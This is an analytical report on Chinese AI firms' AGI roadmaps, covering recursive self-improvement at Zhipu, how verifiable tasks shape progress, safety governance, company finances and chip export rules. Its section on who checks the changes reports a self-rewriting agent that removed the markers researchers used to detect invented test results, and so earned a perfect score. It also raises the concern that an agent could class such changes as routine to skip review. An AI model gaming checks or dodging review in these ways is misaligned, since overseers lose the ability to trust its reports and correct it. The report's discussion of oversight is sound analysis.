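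Tang said that the agent usually got stuck because it didn't know why performance had fallen, and rarely because it couldn't write the code. An agent can't tell from a 20% drop in throughput alone which layer of the software is at fault or what to measure next, and a full test of the system takes hours.

His team therefore gave the agent what he calls dense feedback: small, quick and objective checks that show whether a calculation is correct, where the time is going and which option is faster under which conditions. An agent can try only eight ideas a day if each needs a three-hour full test, but 1,440 if each needs a one-minute check.

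In one case the agent traced a delay through code in two programming languages and found a software lock that the program never released. Fixing this cut the overhead of moving data from more than 30% to less than 1%. In another case the agent noticed that a program was calculating the same thing four times, and rewrote it to run 1.71 times as fast.

Each of these jobs comes with checks that a computer can run, so Zhipu can reuse it afterwards as an exercise for training the next model. The process is recursive because a better model can then take on harder jobs, which make better exercises. This mechanism is plausible, and it connects self-play to recursive self-improvement, since the models' own work supplies the tasks.

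Tang acknowledged that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement and had only "the smallest loop". People still set the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change. Running a model faster doesn't make it more intelligent, but it does speed up reinforcement learning, which needs a model to produce enormous numbers of attempts. Two months later, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That is hard to reconcile with Tang's account unless "fully" is meant loosely.

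The remaining human work could greatly slow the loop. If AI did 60% of the work on a new model instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, development would be only 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4). A tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90% of the work.

Xu Liang's August essay on 虎嗅, which reported Anthropic's result, describes another doubt. Some people expect the first company with a working loop to pull ever further ahead. Sceptics expect intelligence to rise along an S-shaped curve, levelling off until somebody finds a new principle, which more computing power can't replace. Xu adds that models lack taste, or a feel for which direction to pursue, and do badly on new questions that have no data yet. If the sceptics are right, the loop would take Zhipu to the top of the present curve sooner, but progress would then stall. Scores for each round of the loop would help test this,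 because gains that shrink from the first round to the tenth, and again by the twentieth, would mean the loop is running out of improvements.

Tang's evidence shows that models can usefully speed up their own development. Calling this a *critical* route to AGI is a stronger claim, because it implies that developers would fail, or take far longer, without it. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* predicts much progress from larger models and better algorithms alone.

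### Mathematics before continual learning

The top level of Zhipu's 2024 ladder was AI that surpasses humans by investigating ultimate questions, such as the laws of science. Self-learning was one level below. In 2026, AI produced mathematics that arguably belongs at the top level, although continual learning was still unsolved.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. This conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers had been open since 1859.

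On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026). The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't, and proof-checking programs accepted a formal version of the argument.

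Zhang Fan's 2024 wording required only that AI "investigate" ultimate questions, and these results easily meet that standard. They don't meet it on a stricter reading, because a theorem follows from axioms, whereas a scientific law has to agree with observations. For example, nobody could have worked out the speed of light from axioms alone.

The results also didn't depend on continual learning. OpenAI's model answered most problems from a single prompt, so it presumably carried nothing over from one problem to the next. By contrast, a mathematician who had made progress on 372 open problems would have learned a great deal along the way.

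Zhang chose scientific discovery as the measure of surpassing humans, and he didn't require a system to find questions worth asking. A defender of the ladder could reasonably argue for that requirement, since people had chosen the problems. The defender could also correctly say that a system which proves theorems but can't run a hotel hasn't surpassed humans in general. Both arguments rely on standards that Zhang didn't set.

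A better defence uses Zhang's own definition of self-learning, which was improvement without people supplying the answers. A model that attempts millions of problems and learns from an automatic checker already does this. On this reading, self-learning did come before the great theorems and helped produce them.

But OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1, Zhang's example of the second level. One part of the 2024 order is therefore wrong, however self-learning is defined. If it includes learning from checked attempts, it arrived with reasoning, before tool use. If it includes only learning after release, mathematics has come before it.

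### Does the 2026 ladder have to be climbed in order?

The last threshold on Zhipu's second ladder, between Co-work and Autonomous AI, is a model's ability to judge its own outputs. This can be one of the easiest thresholds to meet in mathematics, where a model can write its proof in a formal language and run it through a checker, but it is among the hardest in law. A system could therefore pass the last threshold in one field before it reaches Co-work in another.

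Zhipu could answer that the order applies within each field, and it often does. An agent that can't plan won't complete a job lasting several days, and nobody will leave a model unsupervised after finding that its work needs redoing.

Even within mathematics, though, the order looks loose. A manuscript written from one prompt is a Chat response in form, since the model answers once and the task is over, but it is Co-work in substance because it is a product for professionals to review. OpenAI's model may well have planned, written code and used tools before it answered. If so, it had the intermediate abilities, but then the ladder describes skills that a model combines. That is close to Yang Zhilin's view that developers don't need to perfect reasoning before they build agents.

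The manuscripts also show that a model can be excellent at finding proofs but only partly able to judge its own work. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

### Progress follows the checker

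A simpler explanation for the order is that AI improves soonest where people or computers can easily check its results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

The difference in how easily work can be checked explains much that the ladders of AGI levels don't. Proofs and programs are easy to check, and AI became very good at both. The parts of AI development that models have taken over are also easy to score. They include making software run faster, shrinking a chip component and closing a measured gap between two models. There is no such score for deciding which research question matters.

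Continual learning comes late for the same reason. When a guest tells the booking assistant that the lift is broken, the assistant can't check whether he is right or got into the service lift by mistake, or whether the lift will be working tomorrow. It has to decide what to believe and for how long, and nobody can tell it the right answer at the time.

Tang's account of dense feedback is more precise than the word "verifiable", because it requires a good check to be fast, low-cost and able to locate the error. A clinical trial can verify that a drug works, but it may take years and give the chemist little information about what to change. Engineers may therefore be able to move a task up the order by improving how it is checked. Zhipu's agent got better at tuning software partly because people built better checks for it, with no change to the model.

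How easily a task can be checked is better at predicting which of two tasks AI will master first than when it will master either. Proof-checking programs existed for decades before an AI could settle a famous conjecture, so the models had to become more capable too.

A company could test the two accounts. If the 2026 ladder is right, a model that is good at Co-work in one field should move towards Autonomous AI there before it masters Coding-level tasks in a new field. If ease of checking matters more, the model should do well in any new field with quick tests and struggle with long-established work that lacks them, and this second prediction fits 2026 better.

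### Who checks the changes

Tang has said more than Wu about how people would keep control of self-improving AI. His "Touch High" letter made safety governance one of Zhipu's four priorities, and 字母榜 describes two parts of the plan. Zhipu would build ethics, social norms and the law into the training objective instead of relying on filters around a finished model. It would also put resources on the scale of ten billion yuan into mechanistic interpretability, so researchers could see why a model made a decision.

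Both layers become harder to maintain once models train their successors. Researchers learn little about the next model by studying the current one's inner workings, so they would have to repeat the study at every update, and Tang has suggested weekly updates. A model that writes training data could also pass on a fault in its values without anyone intending it.

字母榜 writes that researchers largely abandoned the idea of a self-rewriting "Darwin Gödel machine" because they feared losing control of it. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues had built one a year earlier, and its behavior gave some grounds for that fear. In one experiment, they asked it to stop inventing the results of tests it hadn't run. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

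经济观察报 therefore calls for independent evaluation. Its proposal would bar any single system from both changing a model and judging the change, require human approval for every major change, and in principle ban the unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement. Companies would need a special licence and continuous audits once AI did most of their research and development.

Alibaba's loop would have trouble complying with such a rule. 李 reports that the model designs the experiments, builds the data and evaluates the results, and that people took no part for more than a month. 字母榜 reports that they took "almost" no part. Both present the lack of human involvement as an achievement, which it is from an engineer's point of view.

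Wu said in 2025 that he was optimistic about living with an intelligence greater than our own, but he proposed no safeguards for the stage that would produce it. A year later his main theme was that intelligence was becoming a mass-produced commodity, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). Official Chinese commentary has since taken the danger more seriously than he did. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. The article didn't call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs notes.

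Anthropic has asked for the option of a temporary global pause, although Chow reports that critics regard such warnings as marketing. Tang's safeguard is more modest and already in use. Zhipu's engineers review each high-risk change before it takes effect. The safeguard's value depends on who decides which changes are high-risk. If the agent decides, a change like removing those markers could be classed as routine maintenance and skip review.

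## Research plans or sales pitches?

Tang Jie's promise that engineers will review risky changes matters only if Zhipu acts on its announcements. A company may publish a roadmap to direct its research, to attract investors and customers, or to show that its work serves national aims. One roadmap can do all three, so evidence of a commercial motive doesn't show that the research plan is insincere.

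### Three reasons to publish

The companies present their roadmaps as research plans. According to Geopolitechs, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says AGI has been the company's long-term goal since its founding. With 981 permanent employees in June 2026, Zhipu needed a plan because it couldn't afford to train a video model, a robot model and a coding model just to find out which mattered most. The engineers who build training environments also need to know early whether the next model should work for minutes or days.

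This explains why a company would have a roadmap, but not why it would publish one. DeepSeek kept its sequence of steps private until its founder described it to potential investors. A commentary on 虎嗅网 comes closest to the view that roadmaps are meant for investors, since it describes Zhipu as presenting itself to the market as an AGI research company. AGI research costs money years before it earns any, and shareholders can see from a roadmap what they are waiting for. A roadmap can also reassure a bank that is choosing a model supplier for the next five years.

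The third reading starts from Chinese policy, which stresses applying AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published about four weeks before Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence, calls for new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The companies' statements support this reading. In *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), Zhipu, then called Knowledge Atlas Technology in English, committed itself to "full-stack indigenous innovation" and to setting a standard for original Chinese technology.

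Wu also adjusted his message to his audience, speaking more cautiously about superintelligence at the state-backed Wuzhen conference than at Alibaba's own. But a policy about using AI can't explain why he included a third stage at all.

### Alibaba's spending

In February 2025, seven months before Wu set out his stages, Alibaba announced a plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years. Fortune (2025) reported that the sum exceeded the company's total spending on AI and cloud computing over the previous decade, and that Alibaba did not explain how it would divide the money. The public roadmap therefore gave a larger purpose to a plan that Alibaba had already announced. In the speech presenting the roadmap, Wu also said that Alibaba would spend more.

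In the speech, Wu went straight from superintelligence to cloud computing. In Geopolitechs' translation, he called large models the next operating system and the "Super AI Cloud" the next computer, and predicted that the world might have only five or six such clouds. If he is right, almost everybody who uses advanced AI will have to rent it from one of them, and Alibaba intends to run one. He assured customers that there would be enough capacity by forecasting that the energy use of Alibaba Cloud's data centres would grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26% a year.

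Alibaba's US-listed shares rose 8.2% on the day of the announcements to their highest close since October 2021, according to *Alibaba Stock Surges Over 8% on Spending Boost and AI Partnership* (Li, 2025). Advisor Perspectives (2025) linked the rise to the promise of extra spending. Caixin Global (2025) also listed seven new models, a partnership with Nvidia and new data centres abroad among the day's news, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise, if any, came from the three stages.

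Alibaba did spend the money. Alibaba Group (2025) put its investment in AI and cloud infrastructure at about 120 billion yuan over the four quarters to September 2025. A year later, 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reported capital expenditure of more than 118 billion yuan over two quarters, though some of the increase came from higher chip prices.

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at Alibaba's cloud business rose 53% to 61 billion yuan, and its adjusted profit more than doubled to 8.8 billion. The division that develops Alibaba's models and AI apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Those losses probably come from both serious research and attracting customers who will later rent computing power, since 饶 reports that investment in AI and the app's running costs both contributed to them.

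Wu has been much more precise about the cloud business than about superintelligence, for which he has given no date or test. He wants external cloud revenue to exceed US$100 billion by 2030 with a profit margin of 20%, and expects AI computing equipment to pay for itself within three years. Revenue is easier to forecast than a scientific breakthrough, but shareholders can hold him only to the revenue target.

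If the roadmap helped the share price, the effect didn't last. 凤凰网财经's *阿里三季度财报* (2026) calculated that the shares had fallen about 43% in 2026 by the time of the November results. In August, a month before that year's conference, Alibaba had sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI.

### Zhipu's accounts

Zhipu has no shopping business to pay for its research, so it depends on investors far more than Alibaba does. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

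| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 190.9 | 953.9 |
| Research and development | 1,594.7 | 2,131.2 |
| Selling and marketing | 208.6 | 177.7 |
| Net loss | 2,357.9 | 2,072.0 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752.0 | 1,964.1 |
| Share of revenue from its online platform | 15.2% | 86.5% |

Zhipu spent 2.23 yuan on research for every yuan of revenue, and 12 times as much on research as on selling and marketing. A company interested only in sales would be unlikely to spend this way. But the research figure includes work on models that Zhipu sells, so it doesn't show how much went to AGI and how much to upcoming products.

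Zhipu's net loss fell partly because a charge on investors' pre-listing shares shrank from 429 million yuan to 22 million once the company had gone public. But the adjusted loss, which excludes that charge, share-based pay and listing costs, grew by 12%.

Zhipu's revenue for the half-year was about US$142 million. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* compares the Chinese start-ups with Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was more than US$65 billion by the end of July, over 200 times Zhipu's annualized revenue for the half-year. Zhipu earns too little to fund an AGI plan itself, so it must first persuade somebody else to pay for it.

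### A formula for commercial value

Zhipu's management has tried to make research and sales into a single goal with a formula:

AGI commercial value = upper limit of intelligence × token consumption

A model's upper limit of intelligence determines which tasks it can do, and its token consumption measures how much customers use it. Commercial value is the product of the two, so a highly capable model that nobody uses has none. In Zhipu's example, using tokens to repair a security flaw in working software can produce far more value than using the same number for casual conversation.

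Zhipu gives no unit for intelligence, so the formula is more a slogan than a calculation. It also rewards using more tokens than necessary. Suppose one model uses a million tokens to find a fault in a payroll system, and a slightly more intelligent one uses only 100,000. By this formula, the second model would have less commercial value unless customers gave it many more faults to find. In the same announcement, Zhipu counts using fewer tokens per task as progress, so management doesn't appear to apply the formula literally.

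Zhipu also gave market estimates for the levels of its AGI roadmap, rising to US$30 trillion in the very long term for redesigned operating systems and upgrades across industry. These estimates are plainly a pitch, though Zhipu warned shareholders not to rely on them. It also listed as a risk that AGI was at an early stage and might not be achieved as planned.

### The July share sale

On 9 July 2026, two days before Tang's "Touch High" letter, Zhipu agreed to sell 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous closing price. The sale raised HK$31.4 billion, more than six times the net proceeds of the January listing. By then the company had used over 93% of the money from the listing.

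The timing makes Tang's letter look like part of the sale. But it can't have raised the price, since Zhipu had already fixed that. The letter could still have been useful, because the bank arranging the sale had a right to withdraw until completion on 13 July, and new shareholders would want to know what their money was for.

The first notice listed general uses for the money, such as research, acquisitions and working capital. Four days later, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) allotted 55% to research, 15% to expansion and acquisitions, and 30% to working capital and other general purposes. It also listed the letter's four priorities, including tasks of more than ten thousand steps.

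These commitments are better evidence of a research plan than the letter, because Zhipu made them to the stock exchange and shareholders can check them later. Zhipu is due to spend about HK$17.3 billion, or 15 billion yuan, on research by the end of 2027. That would require spending about 5 billion yuan every six months, more than twice its whole research budget for the first half of 2026. But the four priorities don't have separate budgets, so Zhipu could spend nearly all of the money on longer tasks and very little on safety and still meet its commitments.

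The company kept its previous promise of this kind. It had earmarked 70% of the January proceeds for research and had spent all of that money by the end of June. Research received a smaller share of the July proceeds, even though Tang was then putting it first, but the amount was about five times as large as in January.

*China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that Zhipu's shares closed almost unchanged on 13 July, the first trading day after its letter, while other AI stocks fell sharply. MiniMax lost 17% that day, although its founder had also pledged to pursue AGI the week before, so such a pledge evidently isn't enough to support a share price. Zhipu's shares may have held up because investors liked its letter, or because they liked GLM-5.2.

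### What Zhipu built next

If a roadmap directs research, the company should go on to build what the roadmap lists next. In December 2024 Zhang Fan said that GLM-Zero and GLM-OS were Zhipu's attempts at the fourth level, self-learning. At the end of that month Zhipu released GLM-Zero-Preview, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to work through mathematics and programming problems.

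The result depends on how strictly one reads the fourth level. GLM-Zero learned from its own attempts during training, so it addressed self-learning in a broad sense. But customers received a model that reasoned better, which is the second level, and it didn't keep learning after release. GLM-OS is harder to trace. None of the main models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3 has that name, and neither project appears in the technology roadmap that Zhipu gave investors in August 2026.

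Zhipu spent 2025 mainly on coding, which the ladder didn't include, so anyone using the ladder to predict the company's next product would have been wrong. Zhipu returned to self-learning in 2026, when an agent running on GLM-5.3 helped engineers halve the time needed to develop low-level chip software. The company therefore pursued the goal on its ladder, but in a different way and with many engineers still involved.

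Zhipu's more recent plans have been a better guide to what it did next. Tang made long tasks a priority in May and July, and in August the company released GLM-5.3, whose main change was more training on long tasks. This is a fairly easy test of the plans, because Zhipu must already have been working on the model when Tang wrote his letter.

Zhipu has been less consistent about perception. On 31 August it told investors that its next base model would aim for "unified native multimodal modelling". In September its management said the company was concentrating on text. Both statements could be true if Zhipu trains a model on images and then does most of its later research on text, but an investor who heard only one statement would misunderstand its priorities.

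Alibaba is harder to judge by its conduct, because all three of its stages require data centres, and it would have built many of them even if Wu had never mentioned superintelligence. Collecting raw physical data at scale would be better evidence, since his third stage depends on it and ordinary cloud customers don't need it. So far Alibaba has put more visible effort into self-improvement using software logs. StepFun has mostly released the kinds of model it said it would, but it hasn't yet produced the world model at the end of its roadmap.

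### Did the levels follow the sales?

Zhipu added Coding to its ladder in 2026, after coding had become its main source of revenue. A critic could reasonably say that the company had changed its AGI roadmap to fit its products. In the first half of 2025, 85% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers. A year later, almost the same share came from its online platform, where programmers were the heaviest users.

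Zhipu replies that every sharp rise in its revenue came after an improvement in its models. Its figures are consistent with this. GLM-4.5 came out in July 2025, and by the end of the year customers were calling Zhipu's models about seven times as often as in June. From the start of 2026 to the end of August, its average price for these calls roughly doubled while use kept growing, which would be surprising if the models hadn't improved.

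This answers the charge that Zhipu chose its research based on sales, but not the charge that it chose its AGI levels that way. Better models brought in revenue before the company published a list of levels that included coding, and both sides can accept that order of events.

A plan should also change with evidence, and a revision is suspect only if it also helps the company sell its products. Zhipu had good evidence for revising its plan, because programming gave its models feedback that a computer could check, and training on that feedback worked. It would be easier to believe that this evidence prompted the revision if the company had acknowledged the old ladder and explained why it changed its mind.

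The upper half of the new ladder also counts against the charge. Zhipu's Co-work projects outside cybersecurity, in areas such as law, finance and education, were at an early stage and had produced no material revenue. Nobody is buying Autonomous AI yet. If Zhipu had drawn the ladder only to make its existing products look good, it would have had little reason to include two levels at which it could fail.

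### Do Chinese companies care more about applications?

Many foreign analysts used to think that Chinese companies cared more about useful applications than about AGI. Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* treated Wu's speech as a departure from this. Yao Shunyu of Tencent expressed a version of the older view when he told the AGI-Next summit that Chinese researchers were reluctant to pursue unproven ideas.

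Financial analysts have mostly continued to value Alibaba as a seller of computing power. After the 2025 speech, one analyst Li cites expected the spending to hold back free cash flow but speed up cloud revenue growth. In November 2026 the Japanese bank Mizuho raised its share price target from US$200 to US$205. It thought new American chip rules would delay Alibaba's cloud growth without changing the reasons to invest. Like the earlier analyst's forecast, this argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being achieved.

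The older view describes Alibaba's and MiniMax's accounts quite well, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek, which neglected a popular app to work on its next model. Zhipu is in between. Jiang quotes Tang's promise not to seek "short-term monetisation from AI applications", but Zhipu also sells access to its models, which is a different business from selling apps, and it has expanded that business as fast as it can.

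### Chips for the later stages

Even a sincere roadmap may be impossible to follow without enough chips. The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres abroad, in places such as Malaysia. In November 2026 the US government moved to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as keeping companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

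Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using their chips, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Sellers also need additional licences to supply chips to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

Wu responded within days. He cut Alibaba's cloud growth target for the following year to between 30% and 45%, and said the company might lower its long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. Alibaba's own next-generation chips are due to enter mass production during 2027 and 2028. Until then, it may not have enough chips to serve all its customers, and its researchers can't use the ones it rents out.

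The shortage matters less for the stages that companies are selling now. Zhipu already runs GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips, and says these chips offer about the same value for money for coding as mainstream imported ones. Running a finished model is easier to divide among many weaker chips than training a new one, because training requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging results.

The later stages need more of both. Alibaba wants to train models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The Chinese-made system it launched in August can run models with more than 2 trillion, but training them is a different task. Self-improvement also requires a model to make an enormous number of attempts, most of which fail. Chinese chips can help here, because making an attempt means running the model. Developers then have to update the model with what it has learned and test whether the new version is better.

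Zhipu rents most of its computing power, and its prepayments, mainly for computing services, rose from 116 million yuan to 1.24 billion in the first half of 2026. It has also chosen methods that suit a shortage of computing power. It improved GLM-5.3 through extra training without making it larger, and it is experimenting with a design that passes information through the same layers several times, so that a model can do more thinking with few additional parameters.

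Zhipu presents this as a research judgement, and the gains from GLM-5.3 support it. But Zhipu also accepts that pretraining sets the upper limit of intelligence and that it will eventually have to return to larger base models. If it returns to them as soon as it can get the chips, the chip shortage probably shaped its roadmap as much as the research did.
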